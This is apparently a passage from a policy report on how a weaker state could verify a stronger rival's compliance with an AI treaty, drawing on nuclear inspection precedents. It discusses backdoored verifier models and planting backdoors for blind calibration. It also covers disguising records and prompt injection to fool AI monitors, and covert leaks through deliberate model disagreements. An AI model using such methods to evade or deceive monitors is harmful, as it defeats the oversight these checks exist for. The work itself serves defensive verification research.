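A large AI model fails the test because B would need to audit the model as well as the verifier. B can still use one to look for possible triggers, since B can confirm a trigger in minutes. Formal proof doesn't solve the problem either, because existing methods are inadequate for language models, according to Bucknall and colleagues. B could ask for proofs about the small programs around the verifier, such as the one that releases the verdict, but not about the model that reaches it.

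Nuclear specialists have favored very simple equipment. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001), in *Authentication Procedures*, advised designers to consider an older processor if a newer one had unnecessary features, because every extra function makes authentication more expensive. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, went further and used punched cards and a processor design from the 1970s.

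One warhead inspection system stores a warhead's radiation signature as 12 numbers, which the host punches as holes in a card. An inspector can examine an electromechanical card reader much more easily than a modern memory chip. The system displays a cryptographic fingerprint of the card, so the host can't swap the card between inspections without the inspector noticing. If the host agrees to reveal part of the signature, the parties lay a mask over the card that exposes only the agreed holes. In a test with a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium, all 100 measurements matched the card.

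An AI verifier can't run on such equipment. A model with ten billion weights does roughly ten billion multiplications for each word it reads. An old processor that does 10,000 multiplications a second would take more than 11 days per word.

The verifier would need modern AI chips, which B can't check. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image a leading chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical. B could pick chips at random and take them apart, but this works only if A has to alter many of them. If A had altered 100 chips out of 1,000 and B took apart 50, B would have more than a 99 per cent chance of getting an altered one. If A needed to alter only one chip, B's chance would be 5 per cent.

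The two states could watch each other make the chips, but this might expose trade secrets that the leading manufacturers and designers depend on. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance unless someone finds a way to protect the secrets. The state with the better chip industry would have more to lose.

### Blind calibration

B also needs to know how good its auditors are. Under blind calibration, each state plants backdoors in test copies of a verifier so that the other can measure its own detection rate. It might work like this:

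1. A trains 40 copies of a verifier. It plants backdoors in 20 and leaves 20 clean.
2. A writes down which copies have backdoors and what the triggers are, and gives B a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change the list later.
3. B's auditors examine all 40 copies and record their answers.
4. A reveals the list, and B counts the backdoors it found and the clean copies it wrongly accused.
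5. The two states exchange roles.

Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, proposes a way to test inspection methods for nuclear equipment. Testers would apply a method to faithful versions of a design and to deliberately altered ones, and count how often it gave the right answer on each. One organisation would develop the equipment and another would test it blind. Brotz suggests this division of work as a model for international collaboration. Nobody seems to have tried it with AI models from rival states.

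B can search with its best tools without showing them to A. Once A has revealed the list, B can score its own answers in private and tell A only the total, or nothing. This deals with an earlier objection that B would search with its second-best tools and so learn little about its real ability.

B can't prevent A from holding back its best methods. Suppose A has three ways of hiding a backdoor, and B's auditors would detect them 60, 30 and 5 per cent of the time. A would use the third in the real verifier. If it uses the first in the test copies, B will probably find about 12 of the 20 backdoors and estimate its detection rate at 60 per cent, although its rate against the third method is 5 per cent.

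As long as A knows which method works best, the result can only err in one direction. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are B's detection rates against each of A's methods, then

real rate = smallest of the *r*ᵢ ≤ measured rate.

The measured rate is therefore an upper bound, apart from luck and any difference in how hard B's auditors try. Luck matters with so few copies, so if B finds 12 of 20, its true rate against the tested methods could plausibly be between 36 and 81 per cent.

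A also has little reason to make the test hard. It would prefer B to do well whether it is honest and wants B to feel able to sign the treaty, or dishonest and wants B to trust a weak audit.

B would learn something from a bad result but little from a good one. If B found only one of 20 backdoors, its detection rate against those methods would very probably be below 25 per cent, and its rate against A's best work might be even lower. In the signing example, B needed a rate of about 43 per cent, so it would know not to rely on its audit.

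B can tighten the bound by also testing itself on backdoors from other sources, such as its own engineers and published research. If B catches 60 per cent of A's test backdoors but only 20 per cent of those its own engineers plant, it should take 20 per cent as its upper bound, because A could presumably use the engineers' method too. Each new method can lower the bound, but B can't test itself against a method that only A knows.

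### The Russian-American plutonium detector

The best precedent for joint building between rivals is a plutonium detector called AVNG. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency took part in the initial design. The United States paid for the system, and a Russian nuclear weapons institute, VNIIEF, built it. AVNG checked, behind an information barrier, whether a container held plutonium, whether the mix of isotopes fell within an agreed limit, and whether the plutonium exceeded an agreed mass. Its only output was a set of red and green lights.

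*AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how a detector's designers tried to win the inspectors' confidence. The detector had an open mode, which displayed all the data when it measured an unclassified item, and a closed mode, which showed only indicator lights. Good performance in the open mode would mean little if the software could behave differently in the closed one. The designers therefore used two computers and let information flow only from the measurement computer to the control computer. The measurement computer received no signal about which mode was in use, so it had to treat every item the same way.

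An AI verifier could use the same arrangement, so that nothing outside the logs revealed whether it was being tested. This would not stop a backdoor whose trigger is in the logs.

VNIIEF demonstrated the detector to American observers in June 2009. The detector was in a secure area, so the Americans followed the work by telephone from a conference room. Each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's work. To show that the video was genuine, the operators waved at the camera when the Americans asked them to, and filmed unpredictable objects such as an airline baggage tag. The observers also chose which plutonium sample came next.

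The samples served a similar purpose to the test copies in blind calibration. A Russian plant made them, and Russian laboratories measured them in three ways. American experts then checked the data and confirmed that it matched the certificates. Good instruments will find the mass of a plutonium sample no matter who made it. Auditors of a test model have no such fixed quantity to measure, because the difficulty of finding the backdoor depends on how hard its maker tried to hide it.

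Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concluded that adversaries can design equipment together, though it takes a great deal of work. The technical experts met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly conference calls. He thought this was too little contact and that the project took much too long, partly because of staff turnover, budgets and politics. The initial design came from a programme that ended in 2002, at least six years before the demonstration. An AI model designed on that schedule would be badly out of date before anyone used it.

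He also stressed that the problem was narrow. The parties had agreed in advance on three properties of plutonium and on the need for a barrier. A treaty on AI would first have to settle what counts as one large training run.

The two countries' experts were also close to equals. Luke observed that the Russian barrier resembled American ones from the 1990s, and thought this was because both countries regarded the same information as secret. AVNG is therefore good evidence that rivals can cooperate, but it provides little evidence about rivals of unequal ability.

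### Norway's part in building a British-Norwegian detector

Britain and Norway were unequal, but they were allies. In 2007 they began the first attempt by a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons to do this kind of research together. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes how they agreed on one design for an information barrier and then each built a prototype. The system used standard commercial parts in separate modules. The inspector could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the removed one. After use, every module except the one that processed the data could be open to further checks.

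In June 2009 Britain and Norway tested both prototypes in an exercise about dismantling an imaginary bomb. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier successfully four times, and both teams finished highly confident that they had met their obligations, despite what the paper calls obvious weaknesses in the technology and procedures.

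That confidence should be discounted somewhat, because the host supplied the equipment used inside the facility and the exercise did not include authenticating it. The working relationship also became friendlier as the days went by, which the British and Norwegian governments thought could build trust but needed managing. Their later paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), separates trust from confidence. A state may trust its partner but have little confidence that it would notice a change in the partner's behaviour. A friendly joint project could leave B in that position.

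A second exercise, held in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment with the Norwegians as inspectors, went less smoothly. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors couldn't work out how material might leave the building unnoticed, or judge whether the host could fool the radiation detector. They left with an incomplete picture of what the facility did. Helping to design a detector had not taught them enough to use it in someone else's building, and B's auditors might have the same difficulty in A's data centre.

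The project also included some of the few experiments on making a tool easier to check. The engineers wrote two versions of the software for the same calculation to learn which would be easier to authenticate. One used Ada, a language that is fairly easy to read but needs a compiler to translate it into machine code. The other used assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to what the machine runs.

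From 2013, the two countries and King's College London also trained students from countries including Egypt, Germany, Russia and South Africa in six inspection exercises. States could train auditors for AI models in the same way, using invented treaties and practice models that reveal nothing secret.

Norway could contribute as much as it did partly because the partners kept the problem simple. They never discussed anything that might help a country build a bomb, and much of the work needed only ordinary skill in electronics and radiation measurement. The British participants found that the Norwegians challenged some of their long-standing opinions. A weaker state could probably contribute in the same way to a verifier's casing, cameras and small programs, but it would have a harder time working as an equal on the AI model.

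### Whether anyone has authenticated an information barrier

Joint design doesn't guarantee that the finished equipment matches the plans. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes how the host could examine inspectors' equipment under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia. The inspectors sent equipment 30 days in advance, the host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination, and it stayed in the host's storage between visits. Each of these steps protects the host's secrets but may also let it tamper with the equipment.

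MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed random selection. The two sides design a device together, and the host certifies several copies. The inspector picks one copy for the inspection and at least one more to take home and dismantle. Every copy has passed the host's checks, and the host can't predict which one the inspector will dismantle.

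If the host rigs all ten copies of a radiation detector, the copy the inspector takes home will be rigged, and the inspector can compare it with the agreed drawings. If the host rigs only one, the inspector has just a one in ten chance of using that copy. All copies of an AI model are identical, and B can already examine one for as long as it likes. Random selection could protect the sensors and some of the electronics around the verifier, but it would not help B find a backdoor in the weights.

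MacArthur and colleagues also barred either side from including a "black box", meaning any part the other side doesn't fully understand. An AI model would break this rule even if both states had built it, since neither would fully understand the weights. The proposal assumes that both parties are committed to the agreement, so it doesn't cover a builder that intends to cheat.

Another approach is for each side to supply part of the equipment. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) outlines a way for one party to supply a module that the other could still trust. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) develops a version in which the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data, and the inspector supplies the firmware,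 the program that runs on it. Each side also has its own unit for receiving the non-secret result.

The equivalent for a data centre would be for A, the host, to supply the machines and B, the inspector, to supply the model. A would control everything that could carry its secrets out of the building, and B would know what it had trained. But B would still depend on A's chips to run the model faithfully, and it would need to be able to build a good enough model.

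In 2020 Glaser and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet authenticated an information barrier. They mentioned one case in which the United States certified a barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it. Governments have therefore satisfied the host, but the inspector has had to take the result partly on trust.

Trust in the measurement system still appears to be a problem, and in 2024 Brotz and colleagues described it as a major remaining challenge. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports an information barrier made of analogue circuits, which distinguished highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium. Its inventors chose analogue circuits because inspectors cannot completely examine modern digital chips. The design is less flexible, because changing the measurement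 means physically changing the circuit. None of these projects reports that a rival state has authenticated the equipment and accepted its result on a real warhead.

Decades of work on these barriers, which compare only a few numbers, haven't produced one that inspectors have fully authenticated. An AI verifier with billions of weights would be far more complicated, so it would probably be even harder to authenticate.

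### Common equipment under the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 dealt with unequal technology by limiting all members to the same equipment. Members could make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution the treaty fixed, as Bucknall and colleagues explain. The limit for ordinary cameras was about 30 centimetres. Before a flight, the observed country could inspect the aircraft to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors and no weapons. It could also insist on providing the aircraft.

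Two other rules helped the members with less technology. The sensors had to be commercially available to every member, and any member could buy copies of the images from any flight. A country without advanced satellites could therefore see the same pictures as the United States. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021, both for political reasons.

Two states could apply the same idea to AI by agreeing to use a modest-sized published model that both have had years to study. They would give up some accuracy, but A would have less private knowledge about the model, and B would have the resources to examine it thoroughly.

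The comparison fails in two ways. Inspectors can test a camera's resolution by photographing a target of known size, but no similar test can show the limits of what a model might do. Sharing is also harder to enforce. Members know that an observation flight produces images, so they can ask for them, but if A's auditors find an accidental fault in the common model, B may never learn of it and so would not know to ask.

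### Building the verifier together

Joint construction could close several routes a builder might use to plant a backdoor. One route is the random numbers used in training. To close it, each state could choose a secret number, and the two could exchange fingerprints of their numbers before revealing and adding them. The sum, wrapped around a fixed range, would be random as long as at least one state had chosen honestly. To prevent direct changes to the weights, both states could record fingerprints of the model at regular intervals and later check that training led from each recorded version to the next.

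The training examples are harder to protect. Suppose A contributes 3 million labelled logs, 300 of which have wrong labels that teach the model a backdoor. If B relabels a random sample of 10,000, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and it might mistake that one for human error. B could relabel all 3 million, which would take a lot of time but no special skill. But A could also write correctly labelled examples that still shape the model the way A wants. B would need skilled auditors to recognise those, so the capability gap would matter for examining the data, as it did for examining the weights.

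Brotz distinguishes between exact and functional comparisons. An exact comparison tests whether two things are identical, and leaves almost no doubt. A functional comparison tests whether something does what its specification requires and nothing else, and usually leaves some doubt. He proposes checking equipment at every stage of its development, from requirements to design to finished product. For an AI verifier, B could check whether its own retrained weights exactly match A's. Checking the training data against the treaty's requirements would be a functional comparison, and no reliable method for it exists.

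Retraining also requires computing power, which the weaker state may not have. If state A trained the verifier on 10,000 chips for 20 days, the weaker state B would need 200 days to repeat the work on 1,000 similar chips. B could instead start from saved copies of the weights and repeat a random tenth of the training in 20 days, but if A had tampered with only one short stretch, B would have a one in ten chance of repeating it. Checking a smaller verifier in full would take less computing power.

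## Third-party auditors and separate verifiers run side by side

Shared tools and joint building would help B audit A's model, but B could also try to avoid having to do that audit itself. Each state could run its own model on the same evidence in a sealed room, and a verdict would leave the room only if the models agreed. Or B could rely on an outside auditor, such as an international agency or a group of smaller countries.

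### How a side-by-side audit would work

Cankaya's working paper, a draft that asks experts for corrections, sets out a design for the sealed room. Nobody has yet built the whole system, but it should fit into existing data centres and use mostly ordinary parts. Cankaya thinks rival states are very unlikely to agree on a chip that both trust, so each brings its own. The only parts both must inspect are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made of two glass fibres fused together. The splitter copies a light signal and has no logic in which anyone could hide a trick.

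An audit has eight steps:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving the AI servers and compute a fingerprint of each stretch. Both states receive the fingerprints. The host also computes them itself, to confirm that the taps have sent out nothing else.
2. The host stores the traffic and writes a list describing each stretch, for instance as a reply to a customer's question.
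3. At any later date, the inspector picks fingerprints at random and sends its choice into the sealed room, which is inside the data centre, over a cable that carries signals in only one direction.
4. The host produces the traffic behind those fingerprints. Identical copies go to at least three computers, of which the host trusts one, the inspector another and a third party the last.
5. Each computer checks the data against the fingerprints and the host's list, then repeats the recorded calculation to see whether it gives the recorded result.
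6. Each computer judges whether the work complied with the treaty. An AI model could do this part.
7. The computers compare verdicts. Nothing leaves the room unless they all agree.
8. The result passes through a relay that the host controls, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light signal. Both states get a copy. If all is well, it contains only the fingerprints that the inspector chose.

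If the host can't produce the data, or the data don't match the fingerprint, the host fails the audit outright. If repeating a calculation gives a different result, the states investigate, because the cause could be a false description, a disguised job or a technical fault. They also investigate if the computers give different answers about compliance.

The fingerprints stop the host from altering its records after it learns what the inspector wants to see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar problem in which an inspector testing models in a data centre that both sides trust may struggle to confirm that it has the right model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire that carries information between the computers and the outside world.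 The taps can't reveal a data centre that the inspector doesn't know exists, and the design doesn't try to solve that problem.

### What neither state has to trust

Suppose A is the host and has planted a backdoor in its own model. If that model were the shared verifier, it could clear A's violations. In the sealed room it can still answer "compliant", but the answer leaves the room only if B's model gives the same one, so B doesn't have to find the backdoor. A is also protected. If B's model raised a false alarm to leak one of A's secrets, A's model would give a different answer and the alarm would not leave the room.

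Separate verifiers address both the capability gap in auditing and the builder's private knowledge, because neither state relies on a model the other built. They also weaken A's case for examining B's weights. B could then keep its weights secret, but A would find it harder to search B's model for accidental faults.

The table shows what can happen when A is the host, leaving out the third party's computer for simplicity.

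| A's conduct | A's model | B's model | What leaves the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | Compliant | Compliant | "Compliant" |
| No violation | Compliant | Not compliant, by mistake | Nothing, and the states investigate |
| Violation | Compliant, because A rigged it | Not compliant | Nothing, and the states investigate |
| Violation | Compliant, because A rigged it | Compliant, by mistake | "Compliant", wrongly |

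People outside the room can't tell a mistake by B's model from a violation that A's model has covered up. The outcome in the last row is the worst for B, and how often it occurs depends on how good B's model is.

### The weaker state's model

If A cheats as host, A's model gives B no help, however capable it is. In the earlier example, B's best model caught 60 per cent of violations, and a model from A without a backdoor would have caught 90 per cent. If A cheats, running the two side by side still catches only 60 per cent. A third party's model could raise that figure. If it caught half of all violations, and missed them independently of B's model, the two together would catch 80 per cent. If both were trained on similar data, they would probably miss many of the same violations, and the gain would be smaller.

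B can partly make up for a weak model by checking more records. If a share *p* of the records shows a violation, and B's model recognises a share *r* of those, then the chance that *n* random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *p* × *r*)^*n*.

If 1 per cent of records show a violation, 300 checks with a perfect model have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. With a model that recognises 60 per cent of violations, the chance falls to 84 per cent, but 500 checks raise it back to 95 per cent. Cankaya assumes that every check finds the flaw if there is one. That is reasonable for repeating a calculation, but too optimistic for judging what the calculation was for.

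More checks don't help if A knows a disguise that B's model always misses. A has good opportunities to find one, because it writes the records and can practise on any public model that resembles B's. A could also try prompt injection, putting text in the records that a language model treats as an instruction. Cankaya lists resistance to prompt injection among the unsolved problems.

B's best protection is probably to keep changing its model. The stored fingerprints let B re-examine old records with new models, so A would need a disguise that also worked on models B hadn't built yet.

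B might also lack fast chips of its own. Cankaya proposes pairing a fast chip that B doesn't trust with a simple processor that it does. The processor gives the chip the inputs for a calculation but not the result the host claimed, then compares the two results itself. The chip can't fake a match because it never receives the claimed result. But if A supplied the chip, A might be able to hide that result in the inputs, which it also supplies. The method also doesn't work for the verifier's judgement, because there is no claimed result to compare it with.

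### When honest models disagree

Two honest parties can repeat the same calculation and get slightly different results, because AI chips round their numbers and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. In Cankaya's design, the host records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together, so that another computer can reproduce the original result exactly.

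Cankaya posted the draft online, and one reader doubted that exact repetition was practical across a whole data centre, since a single unpredictable component would prevent it. Cankaya replied that common software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them, where each step depends on the one before. This remaining doubt is a problem for a treaty that limits training runs. Cankaya would start with checks on models in use and audit finished models until checks on training are ready.

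Exact arithmetic isn't enough to tell whether ten medium-sized jobs were really one large job. Cankaya distinguishes checking that a model is on an approved list, which has a definite answer, from deciding whether a model's output shows forbidden use, which takes judgement. His design lets the states choose the judging software. He mentions two early examples. One is an inspector based on Claude that reads data such as a machine's power use and temperature to tell training from ordinary use. The other reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

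Two states' models would learn from different data and probably differ on what counts as a violation, even if both governments were honest. Suppose both models check the same 1,000 records a day from a host that is complying fully. B's weaker model wrongly flags 1 per cent of them and A's flags 0.1 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, the models will disagree about 11 records a day, or roughly 4,000 a year, mostly because of false flags from B's model.

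The states could let a majority of the three computers decide instead of requiring unanimity. That would always produce a verdict, but it would favour a cheating host. Suppose A's model is rigged, B's catches 60 per cent of violations and the third party's catches 50 per cent. If all three must agree, A's violation leads to an investigation 80 per cent of the time. Under majority rule, both other models would have to catch it, which happens 30 per cent of the time. In the other 70 per cent, the verdict would be that A had complied.

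### Leaks and cover for cheating

Disagreements can also carry information. If A is the inspector, it could train its model to disagree whenever a record mentions a certain secret project. No output leaves the room, and A learns from its absence that the project exists. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as leaking one bit, and wants the two states to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before they suspect that the faults are deliberate.

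Such a limit works only if honest disagreements are rare. With 11 honest disagreements a day, one deliberate disagreement a day would be hard to notice. By Cankaya's count, the deliberate ones would give the inspector 365 bits a year, three times as much as the inspector would get from the leaking verifier described earlier. The states could reduce the leak by releasing one combined answer for each day's checks, but then a single honest disagreement would delay the whole day's result.

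One reader of Cankaya's draft raised a related objection. Cankaya argues that random checks need to catch only one instance of cheating, but the reader pointed out that this works only if an alarm means somebody has cheated. AI inspectors raise false alarms. A cheater could keep its violations within the usual number of alarms and wait for the inspector to get used to ignoring them. The reader added that the false alarm rate comes from the detector itself, so it limits what any investigation can prove, whoever runs it.

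In the example above, if A breaks the treaty in one record out of 1,000 and B's model catches 60 per cent of the violations it checks, B will see about 4,200 disagreements in a year instead of 4,000. To notice the difference, B would have to know the normal number of disagreements to within about 5 per cent, and that number would shift whenever A changed how it worked. The objection has less force for rules such as an approved list of models, where an honest host should rarely cause an alarm.

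A better model would help B by catching more violations and raising fewer false alarms. The capability gap therefore still matters in the sealed room, but it now affects B's ability to build a good model rather than its ability to find what A has hidden in one.

B's model could still inherit a backdoor if it descends from A's. B might save money by adapting a public model from A's country, or by training its own model on such a model's answers. Both models might then fail on the same trigger, so their agreement wouldn't show that either was right. Cankaya warns that cross-checking works only if the computers don't share weaknesses, so they need parts from separate suppliers and little shared code. The models should be similarly independent. He lists backdoor detection as an open question and asks whether the chance of discovery could deter backdoors while methods for checking a model's training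 are still immature.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. Cankaya cites a test in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 chips in a data centre of 200,000 could prove nearly 11,000 passes a day. If every proof succeeded, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.03 per cent of the work broke the rules that the proofs cover. But a proof that a model answered "compliant" is equally valid if the model has a backdoor, so B would still need a verifier it trusts.

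### How often past treaties used outside inspectors

Someone must own the third computer in the sealed room, and a shared verifier might need an outside auditor. Rival states have rarely given outsiders such roles. *Who Watches?*, an April 2026 analysis by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 31 arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. It used a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases.

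In agreements among several states, the parties inspected each other in 53 per cent of cases, a body created by the treaty carried out inspections in 26 per cent, and an existing outside body did so in 21 per cent. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report 33 treaties but the same 99 mechanisms and the same 95 per cent, so the discrepancy hardly matters here.

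One treaty can contain many mechanisms, so the 61 cases are not 61 separate decisions. They also do not show that outside inspectors had failed. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain, two states can manage their own inspections, but a treaty with many members would need hundreds of pairs to inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither country needed help, because watching lorries leave a gate takes no special technology.

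Equal strength may also have made those treaties stricter. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored agreements from 0 to 100 on how thorough their verification is. The three highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow, with START I first at 58.69. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the two sides' equal incentive and capability to demand rigorous checks from each other. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, such as the heavy weight given to the number of mechanisms.

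The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came fourth, at 48.82, and doesn't fit the explanation well. Iran was much weaker than the powers it negotiated with, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out the inspections. But the inspections covered only Iran, so the deal is not a precedent for a weaker state that has to check a stronger one.

States do turn to outsiders to settle accusations. Institutions ran 9 of the 13 challenge inspections that Chennery and colleagues found in the agreements, although they ran only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments don't formally request such an inspection when a great power backs the suspect. In a treaty between the United States and China, the suspect would itself be a great power. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection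 automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

### An international inspectorate

An international body would have to hire people who can find hidden behaviour in AI models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred of them at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, not counting chips. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, so it already loses experienced people. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would regularly lose its best auditors, perhaps to the companies whose models they had examined.

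Andersson Sundén and colleagues still favour a new organisation, modelled partly on the OPCW. They argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. That is an advantage for a weaker state, whose own accusations a rival could easily dismiss.

The body's neutrality would depend partly on its funders. In 2002 the United States, which provided about a fifth of the OPCW's budget, led a successful campaign to remove its first director-general, José Bustani. An international labour tribunal later ruled that his dismissal was unlawful, but he did not get his job back. A rival that paid a large share of an AI inspectorate's budget could threaten its leaders in the same way. Two rivals that paid equal shares might prevent each other from doing this, though either could still cripple the body by withholding its share.

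Computing power raises the same problem. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified and that could run checks without revealing the data. An inspectorate could work there, but somebody would have to supply the chips and probably the AI models that helped the auditors. If A supplied them, checks run there would not really be independent of A.

### Middle powers and independent institutes

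Countries such as Britain, Japan or Brazil could supply auditors instead. No middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), though middle powers can keep some technological freedom of action as a group. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes Australia as a provider of verification. Australia has skilled researchers and no stake in winning the race for the most powerful models. But it is also a military ally and intelligence partner of the United States, so China would probably not regard an Australian verdict as fully independent of the United States. Even formal neutrality may not be enough, since Crypto AG's customers trusted the company because it was Swiss, and Swiss neutrality did not protect them.

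A mixed group might be more acceptable, with some members close to each rival and a separate computer for each member. That would make it harder for one rival to control the result, but every extra computer would add its own mistakes. If five models each wrongly flag 1 per cent of records, independently of one another, they will disagree on about 5 per cent of honest records. Many middle powers would also have to start from an American or Chinese model, and several computers running versions of one American model would count as only one check on American conduct.

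An independent institute could be smaller and pay better than an international agency, but its auditors might still do as badly as the specialists in the sandbagging game. Hiring an outsider helps B only if the outsider is better than B's own auditors at finding what A has hidden. People with that skill mostly work in the two leading countries, for companies or governments with an interest in the outcome.

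An institute must also obey the laws of the country it works in. A government could forbid it to publish its findings or share tools with foreigners. The American order that barred foreign nationals from using one of Anthropic's models shows that part of an auditor's staff could suddenly lose access to its tools.

Institutes in the two rival countries could develop methods together without either having to judge the other's conduct. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to do research on verification that both countries would trust. It treats oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary means of verification. Shih and colleagues write that these mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

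Even with outside help, B would need its own expertise. Asia Society argues that effective cooperation requires institutions on both sides that can evaluate capabilities, define risk thresholds and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. If B had nobody able to judge a third party's report, it would depend on the third party instead of on A.

### The test-ban data centre

The organisation set up to monitor the 1996 nuclear test ban helps states that lack their own monitoring technology. When complete, its network will have 337 facilities that detect tremors and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive particles. Analysts at the International Data Centre in Vienna combine the measurements into bulletins of suspicious events. Any member state can have both the bulletins and the raw data, so a small country without a seismic station can study the same signals as the United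 States or Russia. The organisation also trains analysts from member states and gives them software.

The treaty leaves it to the member states, rather than the centre in Vienna, to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. A government that doubts one of the centre's bulletins can check it against the measurements. The network recorded all six of North Korea's announced tests, although the treaty has never entered into force.

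Members that receive the same data are still unequal in other ways. The great powers add information from their own satellites and sensors, and have more people to interpret it. A host country also has some control over the stations on its territory. After an explosion at a Russian missile testing site in August 2019, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data for a time.

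The method works because tremors are not secret. A treaty on AI couldn't give every member the logs of a data centre, but it could share less sensitive evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest a global network that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and patterns of cloud use. A weaker state could study that evidence with any model it liked, without a sealed room. It would detect a large undeclared data centre more easily than a forbidden training run inside a declared one.

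A common laboratory could also audit a shared verifier and send every finding to both states at the same time. Both could see the full results, because the verifier's weights contain none of the host's logs unless its builder trained it on them. A would then learn about the laboratory's findings no earlier than B, but each state would also learn how to exploit the faults when it was the host, until the two replaced the model.

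### How national intelligence compromised the inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM had little equipment of its own. Governments lent it experts and often kept paying their salaries, while the United States provided surveillance flights, intelligence and much of the monitoring technology. With this help, UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons.

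The technology included cameras that watched Iraqi sites and sent pictures to the inspectors by radio relay. In March 1999, the American press reported that the technicians who built the relay stations worked for US intelligence. They had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept Iraqi military communications, apparently without the commission's knowledge. The relays transmitted the pictures as intended, so the inspectors had no reason to take the stations apart.

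The Iraq case closely resembles a leaking verifier. The strongest state supplied equipment that passed every ordinary test but had a hidden function that collected the host's secrets. Having a third party involved made the espionage easier, because Iraq had to admit equipment from the UN that it would never have accepted from Washington. An AI auditor that borrowed its chips, models or engineers from A could give A the same chance to spy.

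For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made the charge hard to dismiss. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never went back. Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors as UN staff. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC should not pass information back to them.

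UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from November 2002 and found no evidence that the country had continued or resumed its banned programmes. The United States preferred its own intelligence, which was wrong, and invaded in March 2003. A state that believed its own verifier was the best could disregard a third party's findings just as easily.
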